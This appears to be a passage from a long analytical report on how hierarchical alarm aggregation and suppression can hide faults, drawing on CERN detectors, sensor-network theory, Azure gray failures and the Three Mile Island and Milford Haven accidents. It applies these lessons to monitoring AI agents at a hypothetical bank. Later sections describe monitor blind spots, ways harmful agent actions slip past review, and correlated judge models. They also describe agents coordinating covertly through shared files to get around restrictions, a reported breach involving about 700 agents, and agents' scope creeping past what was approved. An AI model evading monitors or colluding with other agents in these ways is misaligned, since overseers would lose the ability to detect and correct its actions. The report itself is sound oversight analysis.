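The software tracks whether an alarm is active separately from whether it is visible, so hiding an alarm does not switch it off. The operator can still ask for the list of children or switch to a flat view that contains everything. The method is therefore alarm suppression as the Norwegian guideline defines it, although the product's current documentation, WinCC OA's *Alarm filtering*, calls it filtering.

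### Floating alarms and double counting

Boccioli and colleagues found that picking whatever threshold gives the right amount of detail in each part of the tree leads to confusing displays. In their example, A1 has three children, B1, B2 and B3, each with two alarms, and every threshold is two. One alarm is active under B1, and two are active under each of B2 and B3.

B2 and B3 reach their thresholds and replace their children. B1 does not, so its one active alarm stays on the list. A1 then counts two visible children, B2 and B3, and replaces them. It does not hide the alarm under B1, because that alarm is two levels down rather than a direct child of A1. The operator sees A1 and a single alarm from the same part of the detector.

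Boccioli and colleagues call this a *floating alarm*. The operator may wonder whether it belongs to the same system as A1. It may also have a lower priority than the four alarms that A1 hides, so the least important problem can be the only one the list describes in detail.

Setting each parent's threshold automatically to its number of children fixes this. A1 then requires three visible children but has only two, so it stays hidden, and the list contains B2, B3 and the single alarm under B1. Floating alarms can no longer occur, because a parent appears only when all its children would otherwise be visible, and the same condition applies to each child.

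Automatic thresholds have another advantage that Boccioli and colleagues do not state explicitly. With them, a parent appears only when every alarm beneath it is active, so the operator can still tell from the short list exactly which alarms are active. If the threshold is two and there are ten children, the parent appears after the second alarm, and the other eight can become active without adding a line to the list.

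The drawback is a longer list. If 15 of the 16 calorimeter alarms are active and one temperature is normal, the operator gets five lines: three single alarms, one dee and one side. If one alarm in each dee is inactive, all 12 active alarms appear, so the method doesn't shorten the list. Boccioli and colleagues acknowledge that many alarms can appear under a parent with many children before any are hidden, and they recommend deep trees with few children per parent. They still strongly recommend automatic thresholds as the only way to ensure a clear and consistent display.

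Even these thresholds fail when an alarm has more than one range. Boccioli and colleagues give the example of a water tank with a warning above 2 metres and a fatal alarm above 3 metres. WinCC OA treats each crossing as a new alarm. If the tank is one of two children under a parent whose automatic threshold is two, the count at 2.1 metres is one, and the operator sees the tank's warning. At 3.1 metres the count is two, even though the second child is normal, so the operator sees the parent's alarm instead of the tank's.

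So the operator gets less specific information just when the tank becomes dangerous. The parent can take on the colour and priority of the worst alarm, which shows how serious the problem is, but the operator has to open the parent to find the tank. In general, hiding can start when the number of children in alarm is only the total number of children divided by the number of ranges each has. With ten children and two ranges each, that is five. Boccioli and colleagues advise against mixing single and summary alarms on the same level, which makes the display less misleading but does not remove the double counting.

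### Adoption and staffing

Simpler versions of the idea already existed. In 2008, ATLAS had summary alarms that suppressed the individual alarms when there were more than a set number of them. In 2013, Boccioli and colleagues wrote that adoption of the refined method had "just started", and it is unclear how widely the experiments adopted it. The method survives in the commercial product, where threshold filtering is on by default, although an engineer still has to set the thresholds. The documentation describes nested summaries that share the same threshold. Sharing a threshold would not prevent floating alarms, as shown by the example above, where every threshold is two.

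The state machines are still in use. *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023) describes how LHCb again used them to automate all standard procedures and, where possible, error recovery. According to *ALICE upgrades during the LHC Long Shutdown 2* (2023), one person can operate ALICE's entire control system. The operator chooses a state, such as one safe for beam injection, and the software works out the commands. Almost everything could run automatically, but the designers added checkpoints that require the operator to respond, to keep the shift crew attentive.

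A single operator need not be able to solve every problem. ATLAS normally hands detailed diagnosis to an expert on the sub-detector concerned. *A true real-time success story* (2018) describes a central shift crew at LHCb working from a summary panel. Shifters on the CMS tracker needed less than an hour's training, and Masetti designed the system so that the detector's safety never depended on them. The software shuts down equipment in danger, and if the software fails, a separate hardware system does so.

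Masetti also saw inexperienced shifters respond to faults by trying one procedure after another until something worked, then writing in the log that the error had somehow cleared. The tracker therefore has a software "wizard" that looks for the cause, records it, and either carries out the repair or names the expert to call. Such experts are still needed despite automation. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) reports that many faults in the detector, which ALICE needs to collect physics data, still require manual diagnosis. The paper proposes a language model that would guide operators using verified documentation.

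### From detectors to AI agents

Much of this would work for the bank's agents. The bank's dashboard could show that client onboarding is running and, separately, that it has a warning. It could show 987 of 1,000 applications complete instead of a green tile, mark an agent as UNKNOWN when its monitor stops responding, and list the branches that someone has excluded. None of this requires the software to interpret what the agents are doing.

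The difficulty begins at the bottom of the tree, where a device unit translates readings into a state. Engineers know which voltages and temperatures a detector part can tolerate, and *Commissioning and Performance of the New ALICE Inner Tracking System* (2023) describes alarms that appear when a value leaves its optimal working range. No such range separates a sound credit decision from an unsound one. An agent that relied on last year's credit record can still take the usual time, use the usual number of tokens and finish in the state DONE, so the rules higher in the tree work correctly but start from a wrong state.

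Detectors have a mild form of the same problem, since a power channel can be ON while a loose cable prevents any current from reaching the equipment. Masetti's software periodically compares each channel's state with its measured current to catch this. The bank could likewise compare the date on a credit record with the date of the latest entry at the credit bureau. But someone has to think of each such check, and an agent would need more of them because it can fail in more ways than a cable can.

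The counting method also assumes that every device has exactly one parent, because otherwise the totals would include some devices twice. Detector parts mostly fit this assumption because their positions and wiring are fixed, but agents start other agents as they work, and hundreds of them may call the same credit-history tool. If the tool fails, the dashboard could show hundreds of faulty branches. If the engineers have given the tool its own branch, the dashboard could instead show one fault without showing which clients it affects.

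Tolerances are also harder to transfer from CMS to an AI deployment. CMS can accept a few percent of its channels being dead because it loses only some data, and one channel is much like another. If 5 percent of the bank's credit decisions are wrong, each error affects a client, and the errors may all fall on the same kind of client.

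## How can a fault disappear between the component and the top-level display?

Whether the bank's operator would notice that 5 percent of credit decisions are wrong depends partly on how the display calculates its figures. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 agents in 20 teams of 50, and each agent has just finished 20 tasks. A healthy agent fails 1 percent of its tasks. A monitor marks as faulty any agent that failed more than two of its last 20 tasks.

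The table compares three aggregation rules. Under the majority rule, a team counts as faulty only if more than half of its agents are faulty, and the deployment only if more than half of its teams are. Under the worst-of rule, one faulty agent is enough for both its team and the deployment to count as faulty.

| Situation | Top status: average failure rate | Top status: majority | Top status: worst-of |
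|---|---|---|---|
| One agent fails 60% of its tasks, the others 1% | 1.06% | normal | faulty |
| All agents in ten teams fail 60% of their tasks, the others 1% | 30.5% | normal | faulty |
| All agents are healthy | 1% | normal | faulty 63% of the time |

### What each rule loses

The agent in the first row fails about 12 of its 20 tasks, which anyone who looked at its record would notice. Averaged over its team, the failure rate is (60 + 49 × 1) / 50 = 2.18 percent, and over the whole deployment it is 1.06 percent. The team normally has about 10 failures in 1,000 tasks, give or take three, so 22 failures still stand out. The deployment normally has about 200 in 20,000, give or take 14, and the faulty agent adds only 12. That is smaller than the ordinary variation, so showing more decimal places on the top-level display wouldn't reveal the fault. It would take 17 such agents to raise the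 deployment's rate from 1 to 2 percent.

The majority rule can hide much larger faults. If all 50 agents are faulty in ten teams and 25 are faulty in each of the other ten, the top status is normal even though 750 agents are faulty. Because the status also depends on how the faults are distributed, 286 faulty agents are enough to change it if 11 teams have 26 each.

Under a worst-of rule, the top-level display shows a fault whenever the monitor flags any agent, even by mistake. If the monitor flags agents that fail more than two of 20 tasks, it flags a healthy agent by chance about 0.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 healthy agents, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A real fault that occurs while a false flag is showing doesn't change the top-level display.

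The engineers could reduce the false flags by marking an agent as faulty only after more than three failures. The top-level display would then be wrongly red only about 4 percent of the time, but an agent that fails 15 percent of its tasks would have a 35 percent chance of being flagged in any 20 tasks, down from 60 percent. CERN's thresholds for hiding alarms involve a similar compromise. A count like the one on the CMS display avoids some of these problems because it distinguishes one faulty agent from 750. A single fault would still be hard to see, because there is one false flag on average and a rise from one to two is unremarkable.

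### Losses across layers

Even a sensible rule loses some faults, and the losses compound with each layer. If each of four layers passes on 90 percent of the real faults that reach it, about 66 percent (0.9⁴) reach the top. To get 95 percent to the top, each layer would have to pass on about 98.7 percent.

The layers can be stages of review as well as levels of a dashboard. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described an online monitor that sends suspicious actions to a person for review. The Indian Express reports METR's list of ways this can fail: an action may fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or reach a reviewer who wrongly clears it. If each of these problems lets through a tenth of the harmful actions that the others haven't already let through, the monitor and the reviewer together stop 66 percent of all harmful actions.

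The multiplication assumes that the layers miss faults independently. Suppose each of the four layers on its own would miss 10 percent of all faults. If they all miss the same ones, 90 percent reach the operator, because the first layer has already removed everything the others would have missed. If they all miss different ones, only 60 percent do. More faults get through when the layers share blind spots, but some kinds of fault then never reach the operator, however often they occur.

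Research on sensor networks provides a more exact model. In *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees*, Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011) study a tree in which N sensors observe the same event and each sends a yes or no. A relay combines the messages from its two children into a single yes or no, and the root makes the final decision. Write α for the probability of a false alarm and β for the probability of a missed event. If α is no larger than β, the relay reports "yes" when either child does, and the probabilities become

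α′ = 1 − (1 − α)², β′ = β²

If α is larger, the relay requires both children to report "yes", and the formulas swap. Each step therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

With 16 sensors that each have false-alarm and miss rates of 10 percent, four steps up the tree reduce false alarms to 0.26 percent and misses to 0.16 percent. But if all 16 sensors reported directly to the root, which took the majority and tossed a coin for ties, the error would be about 0.003 percent, roughly 60 times lower than in the tree.

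The gap between direct reporting and the binary tree grows with the number of sensors, N. If P is the total error at the root, log(1/P) is roughly the number of zeros after the decimal point in P. This number grows in proportion to N when sensors report directly, but only with √N in the tree. Four times as many sensors therefore give four times as many zeros with direct reporting, but only twice as many in the tree.

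*Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) shows that if every relay takes a majority vote of its M children, log(1/P) grows as N raised to the power log_M⌊(M + 1)/2⌋, where P is the error probability at the top, N is the number of sensors, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The power is 0.63 for M = 3 and 0.83 for M = 51, so error falls faster with added sensors in flatter trees. For M = 2 the power is zero, because two children either agree or tie, and breaking ties with a coin toss leaves the error probability unchanged however many sensors there are.

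Relays and connections can also fail, and a failed relay near the root cuts off everything beneath it. In *Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2012) find that the binary tree keeps its √N rate only if failures become rare quickly enough towards the top. If pₖ is the probability of a failure at level k, log(1/pₖ) must grow at least in proportion to 2^(k/2), so the number of zeros in pₖ must at least double every two levels. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001 and so on meet this condition, but a constant 0.1 does not. Failures confined to the sensors do less damage because they slow each step but leave the long-run rate unchanged, according to *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors* (2011).

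These results only partly apply to AI agents. The errors shrink to zero because independent sensors all observe one event, so thousands of correct messages can outweigh a few wrong ones. But if only one of the bank's agents has a fault, the monitors on the other 999 have no evidence about it, and adding more of them would only make the faulty agent's monitor easier to outvote. Two of the conclusions still hold. An operator's system with access to all the raw records can always do at least as well as one with only the summaries, and a monitor high in the tree has to be more reliable than one at the bottom.

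### A vote that loses a member

Masking by recovery can hide a fault without any summary leaving it out. Engineers often run three copies of a unit and take the majority answer. If each copy fails 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the vote fails only when at least two copies fail together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent

Suppose that one copy stops working and nobody is told. The display still looks normal almost all of the time, because the vote succeeds whenever the other two copies both work. The vote fails if either of them fails, which happens 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent of the time. That is 67 times as often as before and about twice as often as a single copy with no vote.

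A failed copy of a component gets repaired only if someone notices it. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study of incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes this as a fundamental problem with masking faults instead of detecting them, because failed components may stay in place until there are more than the system can tolerate.

Retries can use up a safety margin in the same way. If a tool call fails 1 percent of the time and an agent may try three times, one task in a million fails. If the tool deteriorates until 20 percent of calls fail, only 0.8 percent of tasks fail (0.2³), and the dashboard shows 99.2 percent success. The agents also make about 23 percent more calls, which adds load to a tool that may already be overloaded. The university slides *Lecture 5 Failures* describe how extra load or reduced capacity can push a system into a persistent state in which it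 makes no progress. Retries hide intermittent faults best, since a tool that is completely down fails all three attempts.

A fallback model can keep the completion rate steady while accuracy drops. Suppose the bank's main model answers 98 percent of requests correctly and a cheaper model, which takes over when the main one is busy, answers 90 percent correctly. If 30 percent of requests go to the cheaper model, overall accuracy falls to 95.6 percent. Every request still gets an answer, so a dashboard that counts completed requests shows no change.

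### Votes among language models

A deployment can also send the same question to several language models and use the most common answer. The 0.03 percent figure would apply to three models only if they failed independently. If a fifth of each model's failures occur in all three at once, the vote fails about 0.22 percent of the time, seven times as often.

Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

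When two models both got a question wrong, they tended to give the same answer more often if they came from the same company, shared a basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also tended to agree more on errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that models will make different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

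*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of votes among N correlated votes as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With ρ = 0.3, 15 votes vary as much as about three independent votes would, and the effective number never exceeds about 3.3, however many votes are added. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also shows that adding agents whose votes are correlated doesn't make the majority steadily more reliable.

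*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the benchmark's questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on many of them. A display that shows only the winning answer hides this disagreement. It would also make a shared mistake look like a well-supported answer, since the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

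Voting is still useful for some tasks. In mathematics, wrong attempts often end in different numbers, so the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Diversity can also matter more than individual skill. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a question that a mixed group of models answered correctly, while a group with higher average accuracy got it wrong because most of its members shared an error. But the bank's credit decisions are usually a choice between yes and no, so all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

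The same correlation can weaken an automated monitor. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing those answers with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A monitor built on the same model as the bank's agents could accept the agents' mistakes in the same way, and the fault would disappear one level above the agent.

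### Gray failure

A component's own observer can also find it healthy while at least one application that uses it observes that it is unhealthy. Huang and colleagues call this *gray failure*. If both notice the problem, repair can begin, and if only the observer does, engineers may be able to fix it before users suffer. In a gray failure, users suffer and automatic recovery never starts, because the observer hasn't detected a fault.

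A fault often disappears because the health check takes a different route from the work. In one type of incident, a faulty driver cut off network access for a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared physical one). The management software checked on the machine through *heartbeats*, regular signals that a component is running. These went through a local connection to the host computer that still worked, so the machine looked healthy until a customer complained.

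Redundancy can make gray failures more frequent. Suppose a network has n central switches and a request goes out to m servers, each by a random route. The probability that the request uses a particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ

If a request goes to 100 servers and each message crosses one of 16 switches at random, the chance that the request uses any given switch is 99.8 percent. One switch that silently drops some packets therefore delays nearly every request that has to wait for almost all of the servers. The network routes traffic around a switch that stops completely, but generally not around one that drops packets now and then. If each switch has a 1 percent chance of such a fault, going from four switches to 16 raises the chance that at least one has it from 4 to 15 percent.

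Automatic recovery can also spread the damage. An Azure storage server was running out of space, but a bug in its reports hid this from the software that assigned new data. Each time the server crashed, the recovery software treated the lasting shortage as an ordinary crash and restarted it. The server then looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a detector removed it, which put more pressure on the remaining servers, and more of them failed in the same way.

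Huang and colleagues describe a common progression in which the system first suppresses minor faults, then develops a gray failure that users notice but the observer doesn't, and finally fails completely, which the observer also detects. Their evidence comes from selected incidents at one company, so it can't show how often each stage occurs elsewhere. In a talk also called *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still attributed major breakdowns of the company's Azure platform to subtle faults of this kind.

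AI developers have reported similar cases. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's responses. According to the postmortem, which Willison quotes on his blog, the company's tests missed the decline that some users reported, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

In spring 2026, three unrelated changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, led to complaints about its quality. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API, through which other software uses the models, was unaffected. A personal blog, cozypet, quotes the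 company as writing that neither internal use nor evaluations "initially reproduced the issues" and that the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An average across all users would have made them even harder to distinguish, because each change affected only some of the traffic.

The bank's outdated credit records are a gray failure too. The credit-history tool replies within a second, so it passes a health check that tests for this. The client who gets the wrong decision sees a fault that the check was not designed to detect. Slow components can pass health checks for the same reason. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that still worked but ran far below its expected speed, including processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power.

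### Missing and outdated data

Monitoring software needs a rule for what to display when no new reading arrives. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) mention that some real-time applications fill in missing data by interpolation or repetition. In a phone call, repeating a fraction of a second of sound is better than leaving a gap. But on a dashboard, repeating the last reading can make an agent that crashed an hour ago look normal. ATLAS uses its UNKNOWN state to prevent this.

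Leaving out silent components can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents crash and stop reporting while the other 900 continue to fail 1 percent of their tasks. The average failure rate among the agents still reporting stays at 1 percent. If the display counted each silent agent as failing all its tasks, it would show 10.9 percent. In the earlier example, if the agent that fails 60 percent of its tasks crashed, the average would improve from 1.06 percent to 1 percent.

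The relay-tree model has the same weakness. A relay that receives a message from only one child forwards that message, and since it is just a yes or no, nothing at the next level shows that half of the evidence is missing. If the probability of a failure is 10 percent at every level, in the long run one in five relay messages is based on only one of the relay's two branches.

The top-level display can also show old data as if it were current. If each of four layers collects new reports every five minutes, a reading can be almost 20 minutes old when it reaches the top, even if the dashboard refreshed a moment ago. Short faults can be missed entirely. A fault that lasts one minute has only a one-in-five chance of being present when the lowest layer runs its five-minute check. Otherwise, the status summary is back to normal by the next check and the layer misses the fault, although the component's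 own log may have recorded it.

### Faults that belong to no single component

These faults all start in some component, but a deployment can also go wrong when every component works as intended. Suppose each of the bank's loan agents may lend a business up to £50,000. Forty agents in different teams each approve a £50,000 loan to a different business, and the same person owns all 40 businesses. Each agent has followed its rules, but the bank has lent £2 million to one borrower.

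A tree organised by component has nowhere to show this. Its monitors work out each agent's state from that agent's own record, and its aggregation rules combine those states. Any sensible rule has to turn 1,000 normal states into a normal top status, or it would report a fault when nothing was wrong. Average, majority and worst-of rules therefore all miss the £2 million loan. The monitors discarded the owner's name, which connects the 40 approvals, when they reduced each record to "normal".

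Some of these faults lie in the connection between two components. *Lecture 5 Failures* describes failures between cloud systems that typically occur because two services interpret the same thing differently. If the bank's income tool returns monthly income and an agent reads it as annual, the tool and the agent can each pass their own tests while the bank turns away clients who qualify. The fault might fit under either branch, and each team could reasonably blame the other. Azure's engineers had such disputes when a storage or network fault crashed a virtual machine and the detector attributed the crash to the machine itself.

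Agents can also coordinate in ways that nobody planned. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no individual agent has. They also list as risks covert coordination and communication that gradually becomes unreadable to people. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss coordination visible only at the group level. He cited the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that took part in a breach in July 2026 and said that none of them looked suspicious individually.

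Agents can coordinate in this way without any one of them taking a harmful step. One agent leaves a note in a shared folder about a way around a restriction, another reads it and tries the method, and a third passes on the result. A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time detects one agent writing a file, another reading a file, and a third sending a message. It would have to connect events across trajectories, possibly from different branches of the tree, to detect the group's behaviour.

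Sometimes the missing connection is between an agent's past and present states. Arora also warns that an agent's scope can grow gradually as it gains access to more tools and systems, without anyone reassessing whether it still needs them. Suppose an agent starts with ten tools and gains one a week, and an alarm goes off if the number rises by more than 20 percent in a week. The first increase is 10 percent and every later one is smaller, so the agent reaches 36 tools after half a year without triggering the alarm. A node that represents the agent's current state can't show the difference between what the agent can do now and what someone originally approved. Even a monitor with the full history would need a record of that approval for comparison, and Arora notes that many organisations never clearly specify what an agent may do.

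## What do alarm floods and alarm filtering do to the operator?

The operator can still miss a fault that reaches the top-level display. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and act on them, so important ones may go unread. Engineers respond by keeping less important alarms off the display, but this again risks hiding a fault. Accidents at a nuclear power station in 1979 and an oil refinery in 1994 did much to draw attention to alarm floods.

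### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and cooling water drained out through it.

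The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had relied on a light that showed only that the control system had signaled a valve to close. The valve was still open. The operators also saw the water level rising in one tank and, as they had been trained to, worried about overfilling the system. They cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core was severely damaged. According to the commission, the emergency pumps would have prevented this damage despite the open valve if the operators had let them run.

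More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a single button silenced every alarm and stopped all the lights flashing. Craig Faust, one of the operators, testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

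The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators' actions were the major factor in turning a minor incident into a serious accident. Other investigations had attributed the accident to operator error, but the Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. The company that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility did nothing.

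A shorter list of alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but it would not have corrected the misleading light.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes what happened next. Staff shut down all but one of the affected cracking company's units. In the remaining unit, pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas, and one of these pipes failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded some five hours after the storm began disrupting the plant.

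The two operators on duty received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the full investigation report of 1997. None of their screens showed an overview of the process. They could have compared the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it and worked out that the outlet was closed, but an alarm flood leaves little time for that.

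HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failings. The company had also maintained its equipment and instruments poorly, modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

In both accidents, the operators had too many alarms and wrong information about a crucial valve. Better alarm handling can reduce the excess alarms, but it doesn't directly correct the wrong information, which begins at the lowest level of the monitoring hierarchy.

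### How many alarms are too many

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, publishes a guide to alarm systems called EEMUA 191. Its limits for steady operation match the Norwegian ones. One alarm every two minutes is likely to be over-demanding, and the guide recommends aiming for less than one every ten minutes. By the guide's scale for the first ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are so excessive that the operator is likely to stop using the alarm system, which fits Faust's wish to throw away the panel.

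ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures. About 150 alarms a day per operator are very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 are the most an operator can manage. But a daily total can hide a flood. An operator who gets 100 alarms in ten minutes and 50 during the rest of the day is still within the target of 150. The standard therefore also includes a measure for ten-minute periods. More than ten alarms in one period is a flood, and fewer than 1 percent of periods should contain one.

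These limits are so low because, for each alarm, the operator has to find the relevant display, diagnose the problem, act and check that the action worked. The limits are rules of thumb based on industrial experience and would need adjusting for AI agents, whose alerts can take much longer to judge.

### What the software leaves out

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study describes several kinds of rules for reducing the number of alarms. Some remove nuisance alarms, such as a low-pressure alarm during startup, when low pressure is normal. Others remove redundant alarms. If a pump trips, for example, the software can show "pump trip" and leave out "low flow", which the trip causes. A third group sets aside alarms about minor problems during a major one.

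Such rules are meant to make an unusual alarm easier to find by shortening the list. In one experiment that the study reviews, Fink and colleagues (1992) suppressed the alarms that typically follow a reactor and turbine trip. Operators then missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with an ordinary panel of alarm tiles. One operator objected, though, that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. Operators can't tell from a list without the expected alarms whether one of them came late.

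Each rule also depends on an assumption that may be false. A rule that suppresses the consequences of a known fault depends on that fault being their only cause. Suppose a pump trips and the software suppresses the low-flow alarm. The crew starts a backup pump, but the flow stays low because the pipe is also leaking. If the rule checks only whether the first pump has tripped, the alarm stays off the main display. At the bank, a rule might suppress every alarm about loans decided without a credit record while the credit bureau is down. If an unrelated fault had made an agent stop requesting records altogether, the agent would raise the same alarm, and the fault would stay hidden until the bureau was back.

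Other rules assume that the system is in a particular state. If nobody switches the software out of startup mode, it can keep treating low pressure as normal. The bank might suppress alarms about slow tools between one and three in the morning, when engineers install updates. If they move the updates but keep the rule, it hides real problems for two hours every night. Designers can also prepare for the wrong kind of emergency. The President's Commission suspected that the control room at Three Mile Island was poorly suited to a slow leak because the industry had concentrated on large, sudden ones, which leave the operator little time to act.

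When an operator shelves an alarm, someone has to remember to unshelve it. Suppose an operator shelves the alarm from a faulty sensor, an engineer replaces the sensor two days later, and nobody unshelves the alarm. The next time it triggers, the fault will be real, but the people on shift may not know that the alarm is missing from the main list. Something similar happened with indicator lights at Three Mile Island. Two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and each had a light to show that it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Someone found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

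Operators will probably complain if a rule suppresses too few alarms, because they have to deal with the unneeded ones. If it suppresses too many, they see no problem until a hidden fault causes damage. Engineers who adjust the rules only in response to complaints will therefore tend to suppress more and more alarms.

### Six crews in a simulator

In the most detailed of these experiments, researchers from Brookhaven National Laboratory, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission built several kinds of alarm system for a full nuclear plant simulator in Halden and tested each kind separately. Six crews took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator from the plant the simulator was based on.

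The alarm systems differed in three respects:

- The alarms appeared on tiles with fixed positions, on a mixture of tiles and message lists, or within the diagrams of the plant.
- The software removed no alarms, removed nuisance alarms (about 50 percent fewer alarms), or removed nuisance and redundant alarms (about 75 percent fewer).
- The less important alarms were either suppressed, so that operators had to call them up, or listed on a separate screen as low priority.

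The researchers combined these features into eight conditions. Each crew worked through one simple and one complex scenario in each condition, for 16 trials per crew and 96 in all. The researchers measured the state of the plant and the operators' task performance, workload and *situation awareness*, meaning how well they understood what was going on.

The choice of alarm system made little difference. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, whether the software had removed three quarters of the alarms or none. The few effects mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers considered whether poor scenarios or inadequate measures had hidden larger effects, and rejected both explanations. They concluded that the alarm systems were generally well designed, that the control room had plenty of other information, and that the operators changed how they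 gathered information to make up for differences between the systems.

The operators wanted as many alarms removed as possible. Across all the scenarios, they did not identify any important information that the software had eliminated. They preferred suppression to a separate low-priority list, which seldom contained anything useful and which someone might mistake for the main list. But they did not want any alarms removed completely, because they used them to confirm events and work out what had happened.

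The results are reassuring about removing alarms with well-designed rules in a well-equipped control room. The researchers deliberately left out poor designs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage a bad rule does. With only six crews, moderate effects would also have been hard to distinguish from differences between the crews. Operators who say they missed nothing important are judging by what they learned about the scenario, so they may not know what they missed.

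Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Baker and colleagues (1985) tested seven crews with a filter that removed about half of the alarms, and found little effect on performance. The filter was meant to help crews detect events that occurred late in a scenario, but with or without it they detected only 51 percent of these, compared with 81 percent of early events. Fujita (1988, 1989) tested nine crews with a system that ranked alarms by colour. It did not help them identify the first fault, but they detected a second one significantly faster in three of the four scenarios. Fujita concluded that the system made crews less fixated on the first fault. This is useful because crews can easily miss a second fault while they are busy with the first.

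### When the operator has only the summary

The crews in Halden could compensate because they had instruments that did not depend on the alarm software. If the software left out a low-flow alarm, the flow meter still showed a low reading. The operator of an AI deployment may have no equivalent. The status summary and the list of alarms often come from the same monitors, so when a monitor misses a fault, both show normal operation.

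The operator can open the agents' trajectories if the system has kept them. But reading a trajectory can take half an hour, while reading a pressure gauge takes a second, and the operator needs some reason to choose one trajectory out of millions. The Halden operators were reluctant to scroll through alarm lists longer than one screen and often stopped scrolling when their workload was high. An operator who has to search through agents' records is likely to give up sooner.

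Independent evidence doesn't guarantee the right conclusion either. At Three Mile Island, the pressure gauge showed that the cooling system was losing pressure, but the operators misread the situation for hours because nobody had trained them to recognise a small leak. The bank's operator would similarly need to know what a sound credit decision looks like. Customer complaints are one source of evidence that doesn't pass through the monitors. They helped reveal the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, though only after those faults had affected users.

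### Distrust after false alarms

The Halden study describes the alarm system and the operator as two monitors in a row. The alarm system decides whether a reading is abnormal, and the operator decides whether to believe the alarm. Each can vary in sensitivity and in how much evidence it requires. When engineers make the alarm system as sensitive as possible, it also produces more false alarms, and the operator responds by requiring more evidence before believing an alarm. The two together can then detect fewer faults than before.

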